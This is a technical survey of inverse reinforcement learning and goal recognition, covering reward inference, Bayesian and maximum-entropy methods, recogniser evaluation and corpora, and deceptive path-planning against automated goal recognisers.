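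IRL takes its description of the world from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The world has states, actions, and a probability of reaching each state when the agent takes a given action. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a policy gives the agent's action in each state. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on, and Q(s, a) is that total if it takes action a first. Researchers call this description, without the reward function, a Markov decision process.

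IRL infers the reward function R from behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which looks for the best policy given R. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Given measurements of what the agent did in various circumstances and what it sensed, along with a model of its environment, the observer has to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

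### Why a reward of zero always fits

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. Label the actions so that the agent takes action a₁ in every state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a gives the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state when the agent follows its policy. The condition therefore means that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under a₁ as under any other action.

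Suppose a man is either at home or in a café, and at each step he can choose where to be next. He always chooses the café. With γ = 0.9, the café has a value of 10 × R(café), because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on add up to 10. Home has a value of R(home) + 9 × R(café). The condition then reduces to:

R(café) ≥ R(home)

Rewards of 1 for the café and 0 for home satisfy this, but so do 100 and 99, or −1 and −50. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it. In any problem, setting R to zero everywhere makes the left side of Ng and Russell's condition zero, so the condition holds for every policy, and every policy is optimal.

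To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell added two preferences. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, describes them as making the agent's chosen action much better than the next best one, and keeping the rewards small. A linear program can balance the two, using a penalty that a person sets for each unit of reward. In the café example, the gap between the two actions, added over both states, is 1.8 × (R(café) − R(home)). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is 1, the program assigns 1 to the café and −1 to home. If the penalty is more than 1.8, it assigns zero to both.

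### Giving each reward function a probability

The linear program returns one reward function, even when the behaviour supports several equally well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), give an example in which an agent keeps returning to one state, from which the next step leads at random back to the same state or to either of two others. The agent might value any of the three. They therefore calculate a probability for each reward function, using this likelihood for each action:

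P(a | s, R) = exp(α × Q*(s, a)) ÷ sum of exp(α × Q*(s, b)) over all available actions b

Q* is the value of an action if the agent chooses optimally afterwards. Like b in inverse planning, α measures the observer's confidence that the agent chooses well. Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods of all observed actions with the prior probability of R.

The table applies this to the man in the café, with α = 1 and three reward functions that are equally likely beforehand.

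| Reward function | Chance of choosing the café | Probability after one choice of the café | Probability after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café 1, home 0 | 0.71 | 47% | 85% |
| Café 0, home 0 | 0.50 | 33% | 15% |
| Café 0, home 1 | 0.29 | 19% | 1% |

A reward of zero is still consistent with everything the man does, but it predicts that he would choose the café only half the time, so each further visit is evidence against it.

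Real problems have far too many possible reward functions to list. Ramachandran and Amir's program, PolicyWalk, draws a sample of them instead:

1. It picks a reward function at random from a grid of possibilities and finds the best policy for it.
2. It proposes a neighbouring reward function, which differs slightly from the current one.
3. It checks whether the old policy is still the best. If not, it repairs the policy, which usually takes little computation because the reward has changed so little.
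4. It moves to the new reward function with a probability equal to the new function's probability divided by the old one's, or always if that ratio is more than 1. Then it repeats from step 2.

Suppose that, after the man's five choices, PolicyWalk's current reward function gives zero to both places, and it proposes raising the café's reward to 1. The proposed function is 5.8 times as probable, so the program accepts it. It would accept the reverse move only 17% of the time. In the long run, it visits each reward function in proportion to its probability, and its estimate is the average of the functions it visits. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner that wants to act well under this uncertainty should use the policy that is best for the average reward function.

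The observer can use the prior to include other knowledge. If most states probably have rewards near zero, the observer can choose a Laplacian prior. The most probable reward function is then the same as Ng and Russell's answer, provided that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and the policy is optimal. For adventure games, in which an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that gives similar states similar rewards. For instance, once the agent has picked up the treasure, a state with the door locked is similar to one with it unlocked. This prior produced better estimates than two that treated every state separately.

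They also compared their method with Ng and Russell's on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated agent had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards, and the policies based on them performed better. Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal agent, so the comparison shows the benefit of allowing for mistakes more than any benefit of sampling.

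PolicyWalk is slow on large problems because finding the best policy for a reward function takes a lot of planning. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reverses the calculation by sampling Q-values and working out the rewards from them, which is much easier. The method scales better than PolicyWalk and also works when states vary continuously, like the angle of a robot's arm.

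### Learning what taxi drivers avoid

A city's road network has hundreds of thousands of segments, and no driver visits enough of them to reveal a separate reward for each. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), made such problems manageable by treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway and number of left turns. If a learner's routes have the same average feature values as the driver's, the learner does exactly as well, whatever the true weights are. But many different mixtures of routes can have the same averages.

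Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture that expresses no preference beyond what the averages require. Where actions have certain outcomes, each path then has this probability:

P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) ÷ Z(θ)

Here f(path) lists how much of each feature the path contains, θ lists the weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To learn the weights, the program repeatedly changes θ in proportion to a simple difference:

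average features in the observed paths − average features the model expects

Suppose a driver has two routes to work that differ only in their number of turns. One has 1 turn and the other has 4. She takes the first on nine days out of ten, so her average is 1.3 turns. With a weight of 0, the model gives each route a probability of 50% and predicts an average of 2.5 turns. Subtracting this from her average gives −1.2, so with a step size of 0.5 the new weight is −0.6. The model now gives the first route a probability of 86% and predicts an average of 1.43 turns, so the next change is much smaller. The weight settles at about −0.73, where the predicted average is also 1.3.

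Ziebart and colleagues designed this formula partly to avoid a fault in models that score one action at a time, as Ramachandran and Amir's does. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road before splitting. A model that scores actions gives each road out of A a probability of 50%, so the first route gets 50% and the others 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

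They tested the model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving. They described each route with 22 features, learned one set of weights for all the drivers, and predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
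| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Action-by-action model, using its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' preferences at all. The choice between the two learning methods made a smaller but statistically significant difference.

The formula is less accurate when chance affects what happens next, because Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Later work replaced it with maximum causal entropy, in which each choice depends only on what the agent could have known at the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described this as then the most popular formulation of IRL.

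### Goal recognition with a very narrow prior

Goal recognition is close to Bayesian IRL with a prior that allows only a few reward functions, one for each candidate goal. The woman crossing the open square could be at any of 25 points, so a general reward function would have 25 numbers, one for each point. A goal recogniser considers only three functions, one each for A, B and C. Each gives a reward of −1 per step until she reaches that function's goal, where the walk ends. If the observer also knows what each action does and how reliably she chooses good ones, Ramachandran and Amir's calculation is the same as inverse planning with one fixed goal.

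They also suggested a prior between these two cases for planning problems. Under this prior, a few states are likely to have high rewards and the rest low ones, but it doesn't specify which states are the goals.

Ziebart and colleagues combined the two tasks. After learning the drivers' weights, they used them to infer where a driver was going from the first part of a trip:

P(destination | path so far) ∝ P(destination) × (sum over routes from here) ÷ (sum over routes from the start)

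Each route to a destination adds exp(θ · f) to that destination's sum, whether the sum is taken from the start or from the current position. If the best route makes up nearly all of each sum, the method ranks equally common destinations as Masters and Sardina did, by the remaining cost minus the cost from the start. But here the costs are learned from drivers' behavior, so a short route with many left turns can have as high a cost as a long one.

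### Learning one policy for each goal

In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) argue that a recogniser should learn people's habits before it tries to infer their goals. They imagine a person whose workplace is to the south-east and whose grocery store is to the north-east. Two routes to the store take equally long, but she always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If she sets off east, a recogniser that considers only efficiency can't tell which destination she is heading for, because east is an efficient start for both. A recogniser trained on her earlier walks can infer that she is going to work.

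GRAIL starts with a list of goals and several recorded journeys to each, and learns a separate policy for every goal. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning the policies. Behavioural cloning trains a program to predict the person's action in each state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second program can't distinguish its journeys from the person's. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) also learns a reward function, but GRAIL doesn't use it to classify journeys. To classify a new journey, GRAIL compares each observed action with the action each policy would take, averages the squared differences, and chooses the goal with the lowest average.

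They compared GRAIL with GRAQL, which learns its policies by trial and error from a standard reward for reaching the goal. The table gives F₁ scores for six goals in a small grid. An F₁ score combines how often the program is right when it names a goal with the share of that goal's cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Behaviour | Share of journey seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
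| With wasted turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| With wasted turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shortest path | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest path | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

In a two-goal test based on the park example, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1 and GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The simulated agent always set off north for one goal and east for the other, so a program that had learned its habits could identify the goal from the first move. The agent's wasted turns were also very regular, coming before every action. These results show that examples of an agent's habits help when the habits are stable, but not how much they would help with real people, whose habits change.

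The tests were small, with seven journeys per goal for learning and three for testing. Learning by cloning took about 5 seconds per goal, compared with about 300 for GRAQL. But every new goal needs its own demonstrations and policy. GRAIL uses imitation and IRL to improve goal recognition, but unlike IRL on its own, it needs a list of goals and can't recognise any goal outside it.

### A separate line of descent

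Elhadad and colleagues write that researchers had treated goal recognition, IRL and imitation learning as separate fields. The early citations mostly support this. Ramachandran and Amir trace related work to control theory, where Boyd and colleagues had solved Rudolf Kalman's problem of recovering the objective that a controller optimises. Ramachandran and Amir also cite work on economics, poker and robot learning, but none on plan recognition. A lecture timeline from McGill University (2024) likewise goes from Boyd's work in 1994 to Ng and Russell's in 2000.

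Animal behaviour gave researchers a reason to study the problem more than it gave them methods. Ng and Russell wanted to find out what reward a "natural system" optimises, and Ramachandran and Amir mention models of animal and human learning. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists psychology among the fields where IRL attracted interest.

IRL therefore seems to have developed separately from plan recognition, but the two fields overlapped fairly early. Ziebart and colleagues inferred destinations and cited research co-written by Henry Kautz on people's travel routines. Nothing in these papers suggests that IRL grew out of PAM or Kautz's plan library, although citations can't show what else the researchers had read.

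### What happens to importance, conflict and subsumption

Neither Ramachandran and Amir nor Ziebart and colleagues discuss the concepts of Wilensky or of Hobbs and Gordon, so the pairs in this table are this report's interpretation.

| Early concept | Nearest counterpart in IRL |
|---|---|
| Importance of a goal | The weight of a feature |
| Conflict between one agent's goals | A trade-off between weighted features |
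| Overlap between goals | One course of action that collects several rewards |
| Subsumption | A state with high value because it makes later rewards cheap |
| Subgoal | A state with high value but no reward of its own |
| Theme | At most, a prior that makes some rewards more likely |
| Competition between agents | None, unless each agent has its own reward function |

With weights, the observer can compare any two goals, including the student's sleep and her studying, which Hobbs and Gordon's axioms leave unranked. The program adds up the rewards of each course of action and predicts that the agent will favour the one with the highest total, so it doesn't need to detect a conflict between goals or look for a way to resolve it.

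In the subsumption example, having the £120 monthly rail pass earns no reward, but it saves £5 on each journey. If a man travels every day for 30 days and discounts each day by 1%, the savings are worth £130 to him when he buys the pass. If he discounts each day by 5%, they are worth only £79. An observer can therefore also use the purchase to infer something about his patience, which Wilensky's account leaves out.

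IRL doesn't represent named plans or the reasons for actions. Given suitable states and rewards, it could predict that PAM's John will take a gun into the liquor store, but it has no representation of robbery. It can explain why he got the gun only by reporting that this action had the highest expected total reward, whereas PAM could answer that he planned to rob the store because he needed money. A reward that depends only on the current state also can't explain why somebody returns a borrowed book or takes revenge, unless the designer includes the loan or the injury in the description of that state.

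Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) recover some of this structure in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, because the programs their robot infers can include ordered steps and restrictions. For example, from three demonstrations the robot should infer "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A single reward for having the utensils in the pot would leave out the order and the restriction. In new scenes, their robot succeeded more often than systems that planned with a vision-language model but did not test explanations in this way. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration and 28 points higher after three.

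### What behaviour leaves undecided

In principle, IRL separates what an agent wants for itself from what it wants as a means. The first has reward, and the second has only value. But behaviour doesn't reveal where the line falls. In 1999 Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada proved that an agent's best policy stays the same if its rewards change in this way:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

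Φ can assign any number to each state. According to the course notes *Inverse RL*, this is the only kind of change that is safe for every environment and every original reward. Suppose a man walks from home to a shop and then eats, with a reward of 10 for eating and γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 5 for the shop and 0 elsewhere. Reaching the shop now gives him 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and eating gives him 10 − 5 = 5. From home, the total is 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the old reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the new one. The man behaves the same way under both, but under the new reward he seems to enjoy being at the shop for its own sake.

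This matters a great deal to an observer who wants to know why the man went, but little to one who only wants to predict his next step. It can still cause wrong predictions if the observer attaches the reward to the action instead of its result. Suppose the road is closed and everyone who sets off for the shop ends up back at home. An observer who assigned the reward of 4.5 to setting off would wrongly predict that the man will keep setting off all day.

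Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described a deeper problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). The observer sees only behaviour, which depends on both what the agent wants and how well it pursues it. The man who always goes to the café may like it and choose well, hate it and always choose the worst option, or be indifferent and go out of habit. All three explanations predict the same actions, but a robot built to help him should do opposite things depending on whether he likes or hates the café. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable account of the agent's irrationality. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because "he chooses the worst option and hates the café" is hardly more complicated than "he chooses the best option and likes it".

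In practice, IRL programs assume a model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the real relationship between human preferences and behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. They study how far behaviour can differ from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

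Even a mistake about an agent's patience can greatly change the rewards an observer infers. Suppose a woman can walk to a café 2 steps away or a better one 6 steps away, and she chooses the nearer. If the observer assumes that γ = 0.95, he concludes that the nearer café is worth at least 0.95⁴, or 81%, as much to her as the farther one. If she is actually much less patient, with γ = 0.5, her choice shows only that it is worth at least 0.5⁴, or 6%, as much, so she might value the farther café ten times as highly. Seeing her make the same choice every day would not correct the observer's mistake, and would make him more confident in it.

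### More environments, assumptions and cooperation

Watching the agent in different circumstances can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an observer can recover the reward function, apart from a constant added everywhere, from behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. The closed road is a useful change of environment because, if the man stays at home, setting off was not rewarding in itself.

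Their proof assumes that the agent's choices are random in a known way, with better actions more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann question this assumption. A man who hates cafés and always chooses the option he likes least behaves exactly like a man who likes cafés and always chooses the option he likes most. An observer could not tell the two apart by watching more of their behaviour, in any environment.

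To separate them, the observer has to assume something about people that does not come from watching their actions, such as that they seldom do the opposite of what they want, or that they are usually sincere when they say they regret a choice. PAM relied on such assumptions throughout. Its rules that hungry people want to eat and that people don't want to be shot would rule out many of the strange rewards that IRL allows. A program that learns rewards from behaviour therefore avoids only part of the work of writing such rules.

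The assumptions can also cover what the agent believes. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) infers an agent's beliefs along with its rewards. It assumes that the agent knows the basic structure of its task but may be wrong about the details. The paper tests the method on simulated agents in a neuroscience task, catching fireflies in virtual reality. With such a model, an observer could consider whether the woman walked to the nearer café because she thought the other one was closed.

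Another approach, described in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, is a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. The robot does well by finding out what the person wants, so the person has a reason to make this clear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the person's best strategy in this game is not always to act as she would if she were alone. In ordinary IRL the robot only observes the person, as in keyhole recognition, but in this game she intends the robot to recognize what she wants, as a speaker does in conversation.

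The open square shows how a person can help a robot infer her goal without walking any further. Suppose the woman is going to B, in the far corner, and the robot will open a gate there once it has inferred this. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives B a probability of 36% if she starts with two steps east, but 68% if she starts with one step east and one north. Both routes are the same length. She may even be willing to walk a little further if the robot's help is worth more to her than the extra steps.

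When people and robots cooperate, the inference depends on what each thinks the other is doing. A robot that expects a woman to help it could reason that, if she were going to B, she would have turned north early to make her destination clear. It would then treat two steps east as strong evidence for A. But if she didn't know the robot was there, she had no reason to signal to it, and two steps east are an ordinary way to start walking to B.

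## Testing a recogniser, and agents that mislead it

Before a robot opens gates based on such inferences, its designers need to know how often and how soon it picks the right goal. A recogniser can change its answer after every action, so a single percentage doesn't describe it well. Blaylock (2005), in *Towards Tractable Agent-based Dialogue*, illustrates this with a computer user who wants to move a file. The recogniser considers two goals and outputs one only if its probability is above 80%.

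| Command typed | Moving a file | Checking disk usage | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 | 0.70 | None |
| `pwd` (show the current directory) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Don't know |
| `ls` (list the files) | 0.16 | 0.84 | Checking disk usage |
| `mv` (move a file) | 0.86 | 0.14 | Moving a file |
| `ls` | 0.96 | 0.04 | Moving a file |

Blaylock calculates four measures from this session.

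| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Right answers ÷ answers given | 2/3, or 67% |
| Recall | Right answers ÷ actions observed | 2/4, or 50% |
| Convergence | Whether the last answer is right | Yes |
| Convergence point | The action from which every answer is right | 3 of 4 |

Many researchers report accuracy instead, the share of test cases where the program ranks the real goal first. Accuracy is misleading if the program can return several goals at once, since a program that always returned the whole list would never be wrong. Ramírez and Geffner's perfect scores on the block words included ties, and a program choosing one of six tied goals at random would be right only one time in six. Researchers therefore need to report the average number of goals returned alongside accuracy.

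None of these measures shows whether the stated probabilities are right. A program is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Checking this takes many sessions. Suppose a program gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and 140 are correct. That is only 70%, so a robot that opens a gate when the program is 90% confident will open the wrong one three times as often as its designers expect. But good calibration doesn't make a program useful. If 70% of users want to check disk usage, a program that ignores their commands and always gives that goal a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated.

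### Making observations disappear or go wrong

To test a recogniser on incomplete evidence, researchers usually record a complete sequence of actions and delete some of them. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which the recogniser is given 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of a journey, as either the first part or a random sample. In an example run on a parking task, accuracy was 33% with the first 30% of each journey and 100% with a random 30%. A random sample usually includes some actions from near the end, when the destination is much easier to guess.

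Spurious observations are a different problem from missing ones. If the observer misses the `mv` command in Blaylock's example, it only lacks evidence, but if a faulty log shows `rm`, which deletes a file, it has evidence for the wrong goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines noise as the replacement of some actions by wrong ones, and explicitly excludes it. Shamir and colleagues make the simulated agent itself less reliable by adding random noise to its states and actions. Random errors are probably easier to cope with than human errors, which often point consistently towards one wrong goal.

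Test results also depend on how the complete sequences were generated. A person crossing the open square to B can take any of 70 shortest routes, but a planner that always tries east first will produce only one. If a recogniser uses the same planner to predict how people walk to B, its prediction will exactly match every test case the planner generated for B. A recogniser that compares only plan costs also has an advantage, because the planner's agent never forgets anything or takes a wrong turning. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) uses top-k planners, which return the k best plans for a goal instead of one.

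### Two corpora, one human and one artificial

Nathan Blaylock and James Allen made two collections in which each sequence of actions is labelled with the agent's goal. For one of these, the Linux corpus, volunteers at the University of Rochester received a task in English, such as finding a file whose name ends in ".txt", and typed commands until they thought they had finished. Each session used newly generated directories so that nobody could learn where the files were.

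The volunteers made mistakes that no ordinary planner would make. One tried several times to find a file with `grep`, which searches for text inside files. Others mistyped file names, or reported success after misunderstanding the task. Blaylock removed 86 of the 547 sessions because the users said they had failed, and another 4 because the sessions contained no successful commands. This made the corpus easier to use but less like the sessions a help system would handle, since such a system ought to recognise the goals of people who are failing.

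The Monroe corpus consists of 5,000 artificial sessions about emergencies in Monroe County, New York, with goals such as setting up a temporary shelter or clearing a wrecked car from a road. Blaylock generated it in under ten minutes with SHOP2, a planner that breaks tasks into smaller tasks. To avoid getting the same plan every time, he made the planner choose at random which subgoal to work on, which method to use and which objects to involve.

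This isn't quite equivalent to choosing at random among all valid plans, though he believed it was. Suppose a goal has two methods, one leading to a single plan and the other to nine. A planner that picks a method at random will produce the single plan half the time, not a tenth of the time. A recogniser trained on its output can learn that this plan is common, even though its frequency comes from how the planner chooses and not from real emergencies.

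Blaylock's recogniser learns how often one type of action follows another when people have a particular goal. It scores each goal G by multiplying these probabilities:

score(G) = P(G) × P(A₁ | G) × P(A₂ | A₁, G) × P(A₃ | A₂, G) × …

Each new action requires one multiplication per goal, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of goals. The program can also return its three most likely goals, and the answer counts as correct if the real goal is among them.

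| | Monroe, one goal | Monroe, three goals | Linux, one goal | Linux, three goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95.6% | 98.9% | 37.6% | 73.7% |
| Recall | 55.2% | 69.6% | 22.9% | 41.4% |
| Sessions that converged | 96.4% | 100% | 37.4% | 59.7% |
| Average convergence point | Action 5.4 of 10.2 | Action 4.1 of 10.2 | Action 3.5 of 5.9 | Action 4.1 of 7.2 |

The convergence points describe only the sessions that converged. In the Linux sessions, the program's single guess was right by the end in just over a third of cases. Precision nearly doubled when the program could make three guesses, partly because some goals were very similar, such as finding a file by its name and finding one by its extension.

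The test can't separate the effect of human error from the effects of other differences Blaylock lists between the corpora, so it doesn't establish that people are much harder to read than planners. Linux has 19 types of goal against Monroe's 10, its sessions are shorter, and the program had about 450 of them to learn from instead of 4,500. When the program had to identify the details of a goal, such as which file the user meant, precision was 94.3% for Monroe and 90.9% for Linux. It learned which position in a command usually holds the answer, so it could recognise a file name it had never seen before. But it could name a file only after the user had typed it, and recall was about 30% in both corpora.

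Monroe is no longer a very good way to compare strong recognisers. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) reports that both methods it tested were 100% accurate once given 30% of the plan, because the plans for most Monroe goals differ after the first few actions. Monroe therefore tests accuracy only on the opening actions. Speed still varies, and the older method took more than 500 seconds on some problems.

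### What Minecraft removed

Irina Rabkina and colleagues studied how much a recogniser depends on information that only the agent has. In *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents*, a simulated player in Minecraft chooses a food to make or obtain, such as bread, beef or cake. One recogniser, PANDA, uses a hand-written model of how to get each food to search for a plan that begins with the observed actions. Another, AToM, which has no such model, stores earlier examples, merges those that are similar enough, and outputs the goal of the stored case that most resembles the new one.

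The researchers used 100 of the player's plans and 100 records of what it did. They trained AToM on 90 examples at a time and tested it on the other 10, except when they trained it on one kind of record and tested it on another.

| Information given to the recogniser | PANDA | AToM |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own plans | 100% | 92% |
| The player's report of its actions, including what it was heading for | 63% | 90% |
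| Only what an outsider could see, using the models from the row above | 30% | 90% |
| Only what an outsider could see, using models adapted to it | 63% | 88% |

Guessing in proportion to how common each goal was would have scored about 23%. PANDA had the model the player used to make the plans in the first row, and its perfect score there shows the advantage of sharing a planner's knowledge. It scored 30% because the actions an outsider sees no longer matched any plan for getting chicken. In its model, a player who wants chicken moves towards a chicken, but an outsider sees only movement towards a place.

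AToM models how people reason about other minds, and Rabkina and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning helps when an agent's internal information is unavailable. The table supports a narrower conclusion. Most of PANDA's lasting drop in performance came between the first two rows, when the actions stopped matching the plans exactly. Hiding the player's targets caused no further lasting drop once someone had adapted the model. Both programs also received complete action sequences, and AToM had examples from the same player it was observing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how early either program would have identified the goal, or how AToM would do with a player who had different habits.

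### When the list of goals changes

The Minecraft recognisers worked with a fixed list of foods, but in online dynamic goal recognition the set of possible goals changes over time. The program first learns about its environment, then receives a set of possible goals, and then has to identify the goal behind each sequence of actions. A later set may include goals that weren't mentioned during learning. For instance, a warehouse robot may have already learned the layout of its building and receive a list each morning of the shelves people will be visiting.

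Shamir and colleagues compare methods that prepare for this in different ways. DRACO trains a separate policy for each goal, which takes 300,000 steps per policy in the benchmark. GC-DRACO trains a single policy that takes the goal as an input. This takes a million steps, so it reduces training only if there are at least four goals, but the policy doesn't need retraining when the list of goals changes. GRAML trains a model to predict whether two journeys lead to the same place, then compares a new journey with examples for each goal. Its BG version must be given these examples or get them from a planner, while its GC version generates them itself.

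The table gives their accuracy in a maze with four rooms when they saw only the first part of each journey.

| Method | 30% seen | 50% seen | 70% seen | 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | 55.9% | 79.2% | 77.5% | 86.5% |
| GC-DRACO | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| BG-GRAML | 75.1% | 79.8% | 90.7% | 95.9% |
| GC-GRAML | 67.9% | 73.6% | 85.2% | 97.0% |

GC-DRACO's score in the maze stayed the same however much of each journey it was given, which suggests that its answers depended little on the journeys. A program that named the same goal every time would produce this pattern. The same method scored between 84% and 98% on a robot arm reaching for a point, so the fault isn't general. Perhaps its single policy never learned to navigate the maze. An average over all the environments would have hidden the problem.

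### Signs that a recogniser has failed

If the real goal is missing from a recogniser's list, its output may not show that anything is wrong. Suppose the woman in the open square wants to sit on a bench in the middle, at (2,2), but the observer considers only A, B and C. She walks two steps east and two north. With b = 1, the cost-based formula gives B a probability of 93%, and it stays at 93% while she sits for an hour. Under a model in which her next step is likely to come soon, sitting still would become evidence against B.

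If she wanders instead, the probabilities barely change, so before rescaling them the observer should also check how well the leading goal explains her path. A "something else" hypothesis helps only if it can gain probability when every listed goal fits badly. A program that requires an exact match, such as PANDA, may find no plan at all if its model is wrong, but that failure is easy to notice.

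When an agent abandons a goal, its plan stops partway. If the operator on the space station begins the steps for producing oxygen but repeatedly does something else instead of starting the oxygen generator, a recogniser that assumes goals never change has to infer that she probably never wanted oxygen. *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment* (Geib and Goldman, 2003) uses probabilistic model revision to allow for the possibility that she wanted it and gave up. A planner can detect some abandoned goals without a stored plan. For example, if the Minecraft player eats the last ingredient for a cake and cannot replace it, the planner will find no way to make the cake.

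When an agent switches goals, the leading goal's probability falls and another goal's rises. This happens sooner in Baker and colleagues' model that allows goals to change than in their fixed-goal model.

The pattern can be less tidy when someone has two goals at once. If a man in a hardware store wants both nails and a hammer, a program that allows him only one goal may switch between them as he moves about, or give each a probability of about 50%. With a threshold of 80%, it would keep answering "don't know" even though both goals were correct. Goldman and colleagues' model allows interleaved plans, so it can give both goals a high probability.

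### Paths that hide a destination

A late reversal can also mean that the agent has been misleading the observer. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina distinguish simulation, which makes a false goal look more likely than the real one, from dissimulation, which hides the real one. They call a point on a path deceptive if some other goal looks at least as likely as the real goal.

Suppose the woman is going to B, at (4,4), and wants to hide her destination. She can walk along the southern edge to A, at (4,0), and then turn north. The steps along the edge lie on shortest routes to both places, so an observer who uses the simpler cost subtraction gives A and B equal probabilities for four steps, by which point each has almost 50%. After one step north, B rises to 81%. She has hidden her destination for half the journey without walking any extra distance. If she were going to A,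 the tie would last until she stopped there.

Masters and Sardina derived a formula for how close to the real goal such a tie can last. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to a false one, and c the distance between the two goals. At a point on a shortest route between the goals, β steps from the real one, they tie when β − a = (c − β) − b. This gives:

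β = (c + a − b) / 2

If B is the real goal and A is the false one, β is (4 + 8 − 4)/2 = 4, which equals the distance from A to B. If there are several false goals, the smallest β applies, and no point closer than this β to the real goal can be deceptive.

Deceiving an observer for longer doesn't always bring an agent closer to its goal. Suppose only A and C are possible, and the woman is going to A. If she zigzags north and east to the far corner, A never looks more likely than C, but after eight steps she is still four steps from A, as she was at the start. Masters and Sardina therefore measure how much closer to its real goal an agent has come by its last deceptive point, rather than how far it has walked.

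They tested several ways of planning such routes on 50 problems from game maps, each with three extra possible goals. The table shows the share of routes that were deceptive at two points on the way to the distance β.

| Route | Average length | Deceptive halfway there | Deceptive almost there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To the false goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
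| Through the tying point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Through the tying point, avoiding every revealing step | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The last kind of route was only 15% longer than the shortest. Calculating it took thousands of times as long, though a planner could work out most of the probabilities in advance. The perfect scores call for the same caution as PANDA's, because the model used to score the routes was also the one the planner used to avoid steps that would reveal its goal. People might judge the routes differently. As Masters and Sardina point out, when someone reaches a false goal and walks on, a human observer can tell that it wasn't the destination, but the automated observer remains deceived for some time.

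Later work treats the two forms of deception as quantities to minimise. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) scores exaggeration, which means heading towards a decoy, as:

1 + P(real goal) − P(most likely false goal)

If the observer gives the real goal 10% and a decoy 80%, the score is 0.3, and a lower score means stronger deception. To be ambiguous, the planner instead tries to keep all the goals equally likely. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Pereira and colleagues, extends deception from routes to plans in general, using landmarks among other tools. For example, a person stacking lettered blocks to spell a word could begin with the letters it shares with another word.

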